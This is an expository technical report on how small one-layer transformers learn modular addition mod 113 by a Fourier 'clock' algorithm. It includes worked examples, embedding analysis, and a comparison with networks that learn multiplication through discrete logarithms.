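# The Fourier algorithm for modular addition in small transformers

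## The task, the network and the Fourier transform of residues

The Fourier algorithm for modular addition is a procedure that small neural networks learn when trained to add two whole numbers and wrap the result round at a fixed limit. The network represents each number as an angle on each of a few circles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer by how closely its angles match the sums. The best-studied example is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but with only one layer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the procedure from that network's weights and named it Fourier multiplication. Their paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the computation inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity.

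### Modular addition as a classification task

Addition modulo P means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by P. The main experiment uses P = 113. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a walk-through of the experiment, gives the example of 70 + 50, which is 120 and leaves a remainder of 7. The inputs and the answer are all residues, the whole numbers from 0 to 112. There are therefore 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough for a researcher to run them all through the network and record every internal value.

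Each residue enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to that residue. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so nothing in the input puts 7 nearer to 8 than to 90. The network outputs one score for each of the 113 candidate answers, and it gets no credit for a near miss. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on many tables for operations such as modular addition. They point out that such a network cannot distinguish addition modulo 96 from multiplication of the non-zero residues modulo 97, because the two tables become identical once the symbols are renamed. So if the trained weights arrange the residues in a circle, that arrangement has to come from the training examples.

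### The one-layer network

The mainline network, which Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail, reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. This gives each position a running vector, called the residual stream, which every later component reads from and adds its output to.

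Attention comes next. It is the only step that moves information between positions, so until then the vector at "=" contains nothing about a or b. The layer has four heads of dimension 32. Each head compares a vector computed from "=" (the query) with a vector computed from each of the three positions (the keys), giving three scores. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all three, which produces positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the three positions' vectors by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at "=".

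The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows. It consists of 512 neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at "=" and applies ReLU, the function that leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. An output matrix W_out writes the neurons' activations back into the stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into 113 scores, the logits. Write x_0, x_1 and x_2 for the starting vectors at a, b and "=", and A_i^j for the weight that head j places on position i. The whole network is then:

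x' = x_2 + Σ_j W_O^j W_V^j (A_0^j x_0 + A_1^j x_1 + A_2^j x_2)

MLP(a, b) = ReLU(W_in x')

Logits(a, b) = W_U (x' + W_out MLP(a, b))

Nanda and colleagues list MLP bias terms among the parameters but omit them from their equations, and this report does the same. Unlike larger transformers, the network has no LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer, and does not reuse its embedding matrix as its unembedding matrix. The absence of LayerNorm makes the analysis much easier, because everything outside the attention layer and the ReLU is then matrix multiplication.

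A second softmax turns the 113 logits at "=" into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over questions. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The trained mainline network has a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the questions it did not train on, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.9999998 on the right answer. A loss this small can double or triple while every answer stays correct.

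### Two simplifications

The equations above contain more paths than the network uses, and the analysis drops two of them. The first is attention from "=" to itself. Nanda and colleagues measured it at 0.1% to 0.4% on average, depending on the head, and removing it did not affect performance. Balcells remarks that this is expected, since the "=" position has no useful information of its own at that stage. With only two positions left, the weights on a and b sum to one, so each head's behaviour on a given question is described by a single number, the share of its attention that goes to a. The third token is always "=", so the vector x_2 and the query computed from it are the same for every question.

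The second simplification concerns the skip connection around the MLP, the route by which x' reaches the unembedding without passing through the neurons. Deleting this route, or replacing what it carries with its average, leaves accuracy unchanged. What remains is

Logits(a, b) ≈ W_L MLP(a, b), where W_L = W_U W_out.

The neuron-logit map W_L has 113 rows and 512 columns, and each column holds the effect of one neuron on the logits of all the candidate answers. W_L is the product of two matrices, and only their product affects how neurons contribute to the logits along this path, so studying them separately would reveal nothing more about it.

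This step has a larger effect than the first, because removing the route raises the loss severalfold. Nanda and colleagues accept the increase only because the starting loss is so small. An account that begins from W_L therefore describes how the network gets its answers right, but it describes the network's confidence slightly less accurately. The skip connection around the attention layer cannot be ignored in the same way, because the network needs it.

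### Training and grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. They trained for 40,000 epochs using full-batch training, so each epoch was a single update computed from the whole training set. They used the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, with a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW also applies weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. They set the decay parameter to 1, a high value that, at this learning rate, shrinks each weight by 0.1% per update unless the gradient counteracts it. Weights that don't help reduce the loss therefore shrink towards zero, which is one reason the final network is so easy to interpret.

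Networks trained in this way show grokking. They first fit their training examples almost perfectly while doing badly on unseen ones, then become accurate on the unseen ones much later, often quite suddenly. In the mainline set-up, this happens after around 10,000 epochs. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public rerun with the same modulus, training fraction and optimiser settings, reports that one network passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 136 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 10,017.

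The size of the gap depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues found that it disappears when the network gets enough data, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Power and colleagues did obtain grokking without weight decay, on division modulo 97, but they used a two-layer network and close to a million updates. The delay matters here mainly because it led researchers to investigate what the finished network computes.

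### How the algorithm was found

Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, named grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) presented an early version of their paper at a workshop of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the full paper appeared in January 2022. The full paper contained a hint of the mechanism. They reduced the output weights of a network trained on modular addition to a two-dimensional plot and drew lines from each residue to the one 8 larger, which made a circular arrangement visible. They noted the shape and hoped such plots might one day help mathematicians with less familiar objects, but they did not work out how the network computes with it.

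Tom Lieberum then reduced the problem to a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm and noticed that its internal values were periodic in the inputs. Neel Nanda reverse-engineered the weights and found the algorithm. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the result as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 15 August. Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt joined them for the 2023 conference paper. Chan tested how well the findings held for networks with other random seeds, architectures and moduli, and Smith ran many of the training experiments. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation and placed it in its top 25%. In a later review of the forum post, Nanda thought its main value was showing that such reverse-engineering is possible at all, and warned that the techniques were very specific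 to modular addition and Fourier analysis.

### Waves on the residues

The discrete Fourier transform is suited to periodic values. Any quantity in the network that depends on a single residue, such as the first of the embedding's 128 coordinates, has one value for each residue from 0 to 112, which gives a list of 113 numbers. The transform rewrites this list as a sum of waves. Balcells at first found it counterintuitive to read W_E by following one coordinate across all residues, since one might expect to look at all the coordinates of one residue.

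The waves are a constant vector of ones and, for each frequency k from 1 to (P−1)/2, the two vectors

cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n), for n = 0, 1, …, P−1, with w_k = 2πk/P.

A wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles as n runs once through the residues. For P = 113 there are 56 frequencies, hence 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 vectors, as many as the list has entries. The numbers match because P is odd. *Frequency-Domain Analysis and Fourier Transforms*, the companion tutorial to Balcells's walk-through, explains that for an even length the sine of the highest frequency is zero at every whole number and must be dropped.

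Frequencies above 56 duplicate lower ones. Replacing k with P−k turns the angle w_k n into 2πn − w_k n, and the 2πn drops out because n is a whole number. The cosine is unchanged and the sine only changes sign, so frequency 99, for example, duplicates frequency 14.

The vectors are also orthogonal: multiply any two different ones entry by entry, add up the products, and the result is zero. For two cosines of frequencies k and j this follows from the identity

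cos(w_k n) cos(w_j n) = ½ [cos(w_(k−j) n) + cos(w_(k+j) n)].

Each term on the right sums to zero over all n, because the angles are evenly spaced around the circle and their cosines cancel. The exception is the first term when k = j, which is always 1 and makes the total P/2. The same argument covers the sines and the mixed pairs. Dividing each vector by its length gives an orthonormal basis. If B is the matrix with these vectors as its rows, the Fourier coefficients of a list f are B f, and multiplying them by the transpose of B recovers f. The sum of squares stays the same, so we can speak of the share of a quantity at frequency k.

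Every list of 113 numbers has a Fourier transform, even a random one, so being able to write a quantity in the network as a sum of sines and cosines is not evidence of anything. But the transform of a random list is spread over all the frequencies, so a list that can be written with only a few needs an explanation.

These waves suit addition modulo 113 because they repeat every 113 steps. A wave of frequency k completes exactly k cycles over that distance, so it has the same value at 7 and 120. Multiplication calls for different waves. Earlier work on networks that multiply modulo a prime had reported embeddings spread densely over all frequencies. In *The Discrete Log Clock*, Nguyen attributes this to the choice of basis and shows that the embedding of a network trained modulo 113 becomes highly sparse under the transform that matches multiplication. The ordinary transform seems to be the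 right one for addition, and it can also help with training. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani added a penalty on the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding layers, and trained their networks up to three times faster.

### Pairs of residues

Most quantities inside the network depend on both inputs. One neuron has 12,769 activations, one for each pair (a, b), which can be arranged in a 113 × 113 grid G with a along one side and b along the other. Balcells describes this rearrangement as the conceptual leap of the whole exercise. The two-dimensional transform applies the one-dimensional one along each side of the grid, giving the coefficients B G Bᵀ. Its basis consists of every product of a wave in a with a wave in b. One of these products is constant, 112 vary only with a, 112 vary only with b, and the remaining 12,544,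 such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_j b), vary with both.

The products that matter for addition are those in which both waves have the same frequency. There are four for each k. Write C_a and S_a for the cosine and sine of the angle w_k a, and C_b and S_b for those of w_k b. Two of the four products, C_a C_b and S_a S_b, make up both of the following:

cos(w_k(a+b)) = C_a C_b − S_a S_b

cos(w_k(a−b)) = C_a C_b + S_a S_b

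The answer depends on the sum angle w_k(a+b), not the difference angle w_k(a−b). The cosines of these two angles expand into the same two products of sines and cosines of w_k a and w_k b, and differ only in one sign. Their sines expand into the other two products and also differ only in one sign. A plot of coefficient sizes without signs can therefore show that the network multiplies waves of the same frequency, but not whether it has computed the sum.

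### Variance explained and ablation

Nearly all the claims about this network take the form of a formula that approximates something measured. The usual score for the fit is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. If y is the measured quantity, ŷ the formula's value and ȳ the average of y, then

FVE = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²,

with both sums over all the inputs. An FVE of 1 means that the formula is exact, and 0 that it does no better than the average. When the formula consists of a few Fourier components with their measured coefficients, the score is easy to compute: it is the sum of the squares of the coefficients kept, divided by the sum of the squares of all of them except the constant. A neuron with two non-constant coefficients, 3 and 1, has 90% of its variance in the larger one.

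A formula with a high FVE may still miss something the network uses. FVE weights deviations by their size, but the network's answer depends only on which logit is highest, so a small remainder could in principle affect the answer. Researchers check for this by ablation, in which they remove or replace part of the computation, run the network again, and measure the change in loss or accuracy. They may set the part to zero, set it to its average over all inputs, replace it with the proposed formula, or delete chosen frequencies from its Fourier transform. An account of the network is wrong if the network still works without a part the account calls essential, and incomplete if removing only the supposedly irrelevant parts breaks the network. Setting a part to zero is the crudest of these methods because it can give later layers values unlike any they normally receive, and some of the damage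 may come from those unusual values rather than from the loss of the part. Replacing the part with its average reduces that risk.

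## The algorithm in exact form, with a worked example

The Fourier algorithm can be written as arithmetic, without reference to attention heads or neurons. It uses two residues a and b, a set of frequencies, and a positive weight α_k for each frequency k. The four steps below follow Nanda and colleagues' description.

1. For each frequency k, replace a with the cosine and sine of its angle w_k a, written C_a and S_a as before, and replace b with C_b and S_b in the same way.

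2. Combine the two pairs into the cosine and sine of the sum angle, using the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w_k(a+b)) = C_a C_b − S_a S_b

   sin(w_k(a+b)) = S_a C_b + C_a S_b

3. For each candidate answer c, compare the sum angle with the angle of c, whose cosine and sine are C_c and S_c:

   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) C_c + sin(w_k(a+b)) S_c

4. Add the results over the frequencies to get the score of c, and answer with the candidate that scores highest:

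   score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) calls this procedure the Clock algorithm because people add hours on a clock face the same way. A clock has P = 12 and k = 1, so each hour is 30°. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 begins at 300° and lasts 90°. It ends at 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock.

The waves repeat every P steps, so the sum wraps around without the algorithm having to divide it by P or check whether it has passed P.

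Step 2 is the difficult one for a network, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and no fixed matrix can do that. Step 1 only looks up stored values. In steps 3 and 4, the numbers C_c, S_c and α_k are the same for every question, so a single fixed matrix can do both steps at once.

### Adding residues by multiplying complex numbers

The two identities in step 2 are the real and imaginary parts of a single multiplication. For a fixed frequency k, write

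z_n = cos(w_k n) + i sin(w_k n), where i² = −1.

This is the point on the unit circle at angle w_k n. Multiplying out z_a z_b gives

(C_a C_b − S_a S_b) + i (S_a C_b + C_a S_b),

and the identities say that this equals z_(a+b). Adding two residues therefore corresponds to multiplying two complex numbers of length 1, which fits the name Fourier multiplication. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, set out the same fact in the language of group theory. The map from n to z_n is a representation of the residues under addition, meaning that it turns their addition into another operation without losing its structure. One can also replace z_n with a 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by w_k n, and then rotating by a's angle and afterwards by b's is the same as rotating once by the angle of a+b.

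Step 3 also multiplies two complex numbers, z_(a+b) and the complex conjugate of z_c. This rotates z_(a+b) back by the angle of z_c, and the real part of the result is cos(w_k(a+b−c)). If c is the right answer, the result is exactly 1.

Both parts of z_(a+b) are necessary. The cosine has the same value at an angle and its negative, so the cosine of the sum angle alone could not distinguish an answer of 7 from 106. The sine distinguishes them because it has opposite signs at those two residues.

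### Why each cosine peaks at the right answer

The cosine of an angle is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle in step 3, 2πk(a+b−c)/P, is a whole number of turns exactly when P divides k(a+b−c). Since P is prime and k lies between 1 and (P−1)/2, P does not divide k, so it must divide a+b−c. The only residue c that satisfies this is the remainder of a+b after division by P. The cosine at each frequency therefore reaches its maximum only at the correct answer. The same is true of the sum of the cosines when the weights are positive, so the ideal algorithm is always correct.

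The argument uses the fact that P is prime. McCracken and colleagues give an example with a composite modulus, 66, and frequency 11. Moving 6 residues along adds 6 × 11 = 66 steps round a circle of 66, which is one full turn, so residues that differ by a multiple of 6 sit at the same point. That frequency therefore gives 11 candidates the top score and determines only the answer's remainder after division by 6.

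*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a test of whether the formula alone can do the task, using networks trained on addition modulo 31 with two different learning rules. A trigonometric function of this form, fitted only on the training pairs, classified every held-out pair correctly for every random seed and both rules. The formula is therefore sufficient for the task, but this result alone isn't evidence that a network computes its answers this way.

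### 100 + 20 modulo 113

One of the mainline network's five key frequencies is k = 14. At this frequency, residue n sits 14n mod 113 steps around a circle divided into 113 equal steps of about 3.19°.

For a = 100, 14 × 100 = 1400, which leaves 44 after removing twelve full turns of 113. For b = 20, 14 × 20 = 280 leaves 54. The inputs are therefore at 44 and 54 steps, or 140.2° and 172.0°. Their cosines and sines are

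cos = −0.768, sin = 0.640 for a = 100

cos = −0.990, sin = 0.139 for b = 20.

Step 2 combines these four numbers:

cos(sum angle) = (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) = 0.672

sin(sum angle) = (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139) = −0.741

This point is at 312.2°, or 98 steps, which is 44 + 54. The right answer is 7, since 120 − 113 = 7, and 14 × 7 = 98, so candidate 7 is at the same point. Its score in step 3 is 0.672² + 0.741² = 1.

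Other candidates score lower, but their ranking has little to do with how close they are to 7 as numbers. Candidate 8 is 14 steps from the sum around the circle and scores 0.712. Candidates 3 and 11 are 56 steps away, almost directly opposite, and score −0.9996. Candidate 15 is one step away, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, and it scores 0.998. Candidate 112, which is off by 8 in the other direction, has the same score.

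### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, frequency 14 alone would be enough to answer every question correctly, but the margin is small. The right answer scores 1, and the two best wrong answers score about 0.9985.

Changing to another frequency would not help. When P is prime, multiplying the offsets from the right answer by the frequency k only rearranges them, so every frequency produces the same 113 scores in a different order, and two wrong candidates always lie one step from the sum. These candidates differ from the right answer by 8 at frequency 14 and by 1 at frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues use this rearrangement to compare neurons of different frequencies. After relabelling the residues, they can treat every neuron as if it had frequency 1.

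The remedy is to use several frequencies at once, since the candidates that nearly tie at one frequency are usually far apart at another. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with the mainline network's own frequencies. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two together give it almost nothing, against 2 for the right answer. An answer wrong by 16 still does well, with 0.994 and 0.962. Frequency 52 then lowers its total, because there it scores −0.65. (Their appendix prints −0.56 for this value, but direct calculation gives −0.651.)

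The table gives the scores for 100 + 20 at all five key frequencies with every weight set to 1. The totals come from the unrounded values.

| Candidate | Offset from 7 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
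| 19 | 12 | −0.997 | −0.207 | −0.608 | −0.969 | −0.990 | −3.771 |
| 23 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |
| 29 | 22 | −0.152 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 2.389 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are candidates 23 and 104, which are tied at 16 above and 16 below 7, after wrapping. The next highest are off by 22 and then by 33, with a total of 2.310 for those off by 33. The smallest gap between the right answer's total and a wrong one's has grown from 0.0015 with one frequency to 2.41 with five.

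The calculation for 100 + 20 covers all 12,769 questions, because the score depends on a, b and c only through a+b−c. Every question has the same list of 113 scores, shifted so that the score of 5 falls on the right answer.

The right answer wins because all five cosines reach their maximum only there, but they cancel only partly at the wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues describe the effect as constructive interference at the right answer and destructive interference everywhere else, which somewhat overstates the cancellation when there are only five waves. Each cosine sums to zero over all 113 candidates, so the totals for the wrong answers average −5/112, or about −0.04, but they are widely spread around this average. The squares of one cosine sum to 113/2, and cosines of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the squares of the 113 totals sum to 5 × 113/2 = 282.5. The right answer accounts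 for 25 of this, which leaves a typical wrong total of about 1.5 in size, positive or negative.

### More frequencies and wider gaps

For a wrong answer that is off by d, the gap to the right answer is

gap(d) = Σ_k α_k (1 − cos(w_k d)).

Every term in this sum is positive, so in the ideal algorithm each extra frequency widens the gap between the right answer's score and every wrong answer's score. It may raise a wrong answer's score, but always by less than it raises the right answer's.

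McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies are needed for a gap of useful size. They suppose that m frequencies are picked at random with equal weights, and ask when every gap will exceed a chosen fraction δ of the right answer's score, with probability at least ρ. Their condition is

m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = π/e³, about 0.156, and ρ = ½, the formula reduces to m > ln P. For P = 113, ln P is 4.73, so five random frequencies should have at least an even chance of producing gaps above 0.78. The mainline network's five frequencies produce a gap about three times that size. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola that fits well only near the peak, and McCracken and colleagues call the prediction a heuristic, so the formula is more useful for its rate of growth than for its exact numbers. The required number of frequencies grows with the logarithm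 of the modulus, so squaring P roughly doubles it.

At the other extreme, an algorithm could use all (P−1)/2 frequencies. For any nonzero d, the cosines cos(2πkd/P) sum to zero over k = 0 to P−1. The k = 0 term is 1, so the remaining terms sum to −1. Those terms form equal pairs, k with P−k, so the frequencies from 1 to (P−1)/2 sum to −0.5. With P = 113 and equal weights of 1, the right answer scores 56, and interference reduces every wrong answer to the same score of −0.5.

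Some trained networks do use every frequency, though they don't reach this ideal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found all 11 frequencies among its neurons. For the mathematics they replaced ReLU with squaring. Each frequency then contributes its usual cosine multiplied by cos²(w_k(a−b)/2), a factor that depends on the difference angle. This factor equals ½ + ½ cos(w_k(a−b)), and multiplying it out gives

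½ cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2b−c)).

Summed over all frequencies, the first term produces a spike at the right answer, and the other two produce spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. For 100 + 20 modulo 113, such a network would give raised scores to the wrong answers 87 and 40. The right answer still scores highest, but the size of its lead depends on these extra spikes, which the ideal algorithm doesn't produce.

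### From gaps to loss

The weights α_k do not affect which answer wins, provided they are positive, but they do affect the loss. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the right answer's exponential gives the cross-entropy loss in terms of the gaps alone:

loss = ln(1 + Σ_(d≠0) e^(−gap(d))).

With all five weights at 1, the sum is about 1.80 and the loss about 1.03. The ideal algorithm then gets every question right but gives the right answer a probability of only 36%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies every gap by that number, and because the gaps appear in an exponent, the loss falls very quickly as the weights grow. At a weight of 5 it is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. By then the two answers that are wrong by 16 account for about half of the loss, and each further unit of weight divides it by roughly e^2.41, or 11. A weight of about 6.8 per frequency gives a loss close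 to the mainline network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The network's real weights are not equal, so 6.8 only indicates their scale.

By the same formula, a single frequency would give a much higher loss than five frequencies at 6.8 each, which have a total weight of 34. If one frequency had all of that weight, the loss would be about 2.05. The right answer would still have the highest probability, at 13%, but its neighbours on the circle would be almost as likely. Matching the mainline loss with one frequency would require a weight of about 10,300.

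Training makes weights of that size hard to reach. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that once a network answers its training questions correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by increasing its logits, which usually requires larger parameters. Weight decay shrinks the parameters, and training settles where the two effects balance. Training therefore favors solutions that reach a given loss with smaller parameters. A network with several frequencies needs far smaller logits than a network with one to reach the same loss, which probably explains why networks use more than one. This fits the experiments of McCracken and colleagues, who found single-frequency solutions only rarely, and only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

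The margin calculation explains why one frequency is too few, but it does not predict that the mainline network would end up with five. Taken alone, it would suggest using all 56, since a total weight of 34 spread evenly over them would give a loss of around 10⁻¹³. But the calculation fixes the total weight in the logits, not the size of the parameters that produce it, and each extra frequency needs its own directions in the embedding and its own neurons.

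## The embedding: residues placed on a few circles

Without the "=" token, the trained embedding matrix W_E has 113 columns, one for each residue, and 128 rows, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. To find which frequencies the embedding contains, Nanda and colleagues take the Fourier transform along each row. For each frequency, they then collect the cosine and sine coefficients from all 128 rows and compute their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm measures how strongly the embedding varies at that frequency, regardless of which coordinates vary.

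In the mainline network, six of the 56 norms are well above zero and the rest are negligible. Five of the six belong to the key frequencies. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) attributes the sixth to frequency 31, based on the network's public weights. Later parts of the network make little use of this frequency.

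### The plane of each frequency

The norm gives the strength of a frequency but not its direction. Let E_a be the column of W_E for residue a. Two weighted averages of the columns recover the directions:

C_k = (2/P) Σ_a cos(w_k a) E_a

S_k = (2/P) Σ_a sin(w_k a) E_a

Each is a vector of 128 numbers, unlike the single numbers C_a and S_a of the worked example. Adding up all the frequencies gives back the embedding exactly:

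E_a = Ē + Σ_k [cos(w_k a) C_k + sin(w_k a) S_k], for k = 1, …, 56,

where Ē is the average column. In the mainline network only six terms of this sum are large, so the residues vary almost entirely within 12 of the 128 available dimensions.

Each term places the residue on a plane spanned by C_k and S_k, at the angle w_k a. For example, residue 100 has the component −0.768 C_14 + 0.640 S_14 at frequency 14, and these coefficients are the cosine and sine used in step 1 of the algorithm. The residues come in a different order on each plane. Residue 7 lies between 15 and 112 at frequency 14, but between 18 and 109 at frequency 41.

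Principal component analysis, the usual way of plotting high-dimensional points, finds the directions in which the points vary most. When two frequencies have similar strengths, the leading components may mix them and obscure their circles, so 575-lab's rerun includes plots that project the embedding one frequency at a time. When one frequency is clearly the strongest, the first two components should show its circle, as they do in an animation by Eric Michaud that Nanda cites in the comments on his and Lieberum's post. The embedding from the start of training already looks roughly circular when projected onto the same two axes. Nanda calls this his favourite evidence that the final solution was partly present at initialisation, though he considers the evidence on that question fairly weak.

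### Circles or ellipses

Any embedding matrix would produce part of this picture. Even with random weights, the points cos(w_k a) C_k + sin(w_k a) S_k lie on an ellipse. They lie on a circle only if C_k and S_k have the same length and are perpendicular.

Fuentes and colleagues measured how closely the mainline network meets this condition. They put C_k and S_k side by side in a 128 × 2 matrix and computed its condition number, which equals the ratio of the ellipse's longest radius to its shortest. For the five key frequencies the ratio lies between 1.003 and 1.027, so the ellipses are circles to within 3%. For comparison, they built 20 planes from the same embedding, replacing the cosine and sine with random pairs of orthonormal functions. The median ratio for these planes was 1.34 and the largest was 2.67.

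The algorithm would also work with ellipses, because a later matrix can undo the stretching as long as C_k and S_k are not parallel. The circles probably come from a symmetry of the task. Adding the same number to every a and to every answer leaves the addition table correct, so no direction within a plane is special.

### Why the sparsity is learned

Multiplying W_E by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the embedding is a lookup table with 113 × 128 = 14,464 adjustable entries. Each row can store any function of a residue as a list of 113 values, and a cosine takes the same space as an arbitrary function. Because there are more rows than residues, the table could represent every function at once through weighted sums of its rows, or give each residue its own direction. Neither the input format nor the architecture limits the embedding to a few waves.

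Random starting weights don't favour a few frequencies either. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the 56 norms differ by only about 4% by chance, so the six peaks must come from training.

The Gini coefficient, familiar as a measure of income inequality, summarises how unevenly the norms are distributed. Sort the n norms from smallest to largest and call them x_1 to x_n. Then

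G = Σ_i (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ_i x_i).

The coefficient is 0 when all the norms are equal. If m of the n norms are equal and the rest are zero, it is 1 − m/n, so six equal peaks among 56 frequencies would give 0.89. The random starting weights just described would give about 0.025. Nanda and colleagues report values from 0.62 to 0.80 for the embeddings of six networks trained on larger shares of the same addition table. In the mainline network, the coefficient rises sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the test loss falls and weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers. However, networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay can generalise without sparse embeddings.

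The coefficient is sensitive to a faint background spread over many frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that excludes it, called Fourier frequency density. This is the share of cosine and sine components whose norm is more than half that of the largest component of the same kind. On modular addition, it falls as test accuracy rises.

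### What a sparse embedding leaves open

A peak in the spectrum shows that the embedding represents a frequency, but not that the network uses it. Frequency 31, for example, has a peak in the embedding but no component of significant size in the neuron-logit map W_L. Its survival is a little puzzling, because under weight decay a direction with no effect on the loss would lose about 63% of its length over 1,000 updates, and frequency 31 is still there after 40,000. It probably still has some small effect. Fuentes and colleagues describe its connection to the output as much weaker than those of the key frequencies, rather than absent.

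The embedding matrix W_E is generally less selective than W_L. W_L is sparser in all 27 other networks for which Nanda and colleagues list Gini coefficients. They use W_L to identify the key frequencies of a new network.

A sparse embedding does not show which operation a network has learned. Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and found that subtraction produces much the same sparse embedding as addition. This makes sense because both operations need the same sines and cosines of a and b. The two embeddings are also partly interchangeable. A new network trained on one operation generalised sooner when it used a frozen embedding from a network trained on the other.

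Multiplication behaved differently. Frozen embeddings from addition or subtraction hindered training on multiplication, and its frozen embedding hindered training on the other two. Its spectrum also differed, with all frequencies about equally strong and the cosine components larger than the sine components.

### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Nguyen tested that conclusion on a network that multiplies modulo 113. He kept the mainline experiment's architecture and training settings and changed only the operation. He left out zero, since any product with zero is zero, which left 112 × 112 = 12,544 pairs. The network trained on 3,763 of them. It fitted these by about epoch 500, generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and eventually answered every held-out pair correctly.

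The analysis depends on a relabelling that turns multiplication into addition. The powers of 3 modulo 113, starting from 3⁰ = 1, run through 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40 and so on, reaching each of the 112 non-zero residues once before returning to 1. The discrete logarithm of a residue is the exponent that produces it, so the logarithm of 81 is 4 and that of 40 is 7. Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so the product 81 × 40 has logarithm 11. Both 3¹¹ and 81 × 40 = 3,240 leave a remainder of 76 when divided by 113. The exponents wrap round at 112, so multiplying non-zero residues modulo 113 is equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 112.

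Nguyen transformed the same embedding twice, once with its columns in the order 1, 2, 3, … and once in the order of their logarithms. Reordering the columns changes none of the numbers in them, but it changed the spectrum completely:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Inverse participation ratio (roughly, how many frequencies share the energy) | 52.7 | 4.1 |
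| Frequencies above five times the median norm | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

"Energy" here means the sum of squared coefficients. A faint background is enough to explain why the Gini coefficient is only 0.579 for a spectrum with four peaks. Four equal peaks, with every other frequency at 4% of their height, would give the same value, and the peaks would still hold 98% of the energy.

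The order of the residues comes from the multiplication table, not from the embedding. This leaves little room for overfitting, whereas sorting by the data's own values would make even random numbers look smooth. The only free choice is the base. Replacing 3 with another number whose powers reach every residue renumbers the frequencies but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged.

The ordinary spectrum looked so flat because, by a classical result on Gauss sums, a perfect circle in the discrete logarithm has exactly the same norm at all 56 ordinary frequencies. A network that uses a few such circles therefore appears to use every ordinary frequency. Nguyen's ordinary transform is slightly off because he uses waves of period 112 for both orderings of the residues, whereas the natural period for addition modulo 113 is 113. This mismatch would blur a sharp peak into its neighbours but would not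 flatten the whole spectrum, and Furuta and colleagues had independently found the same dense spectrum.

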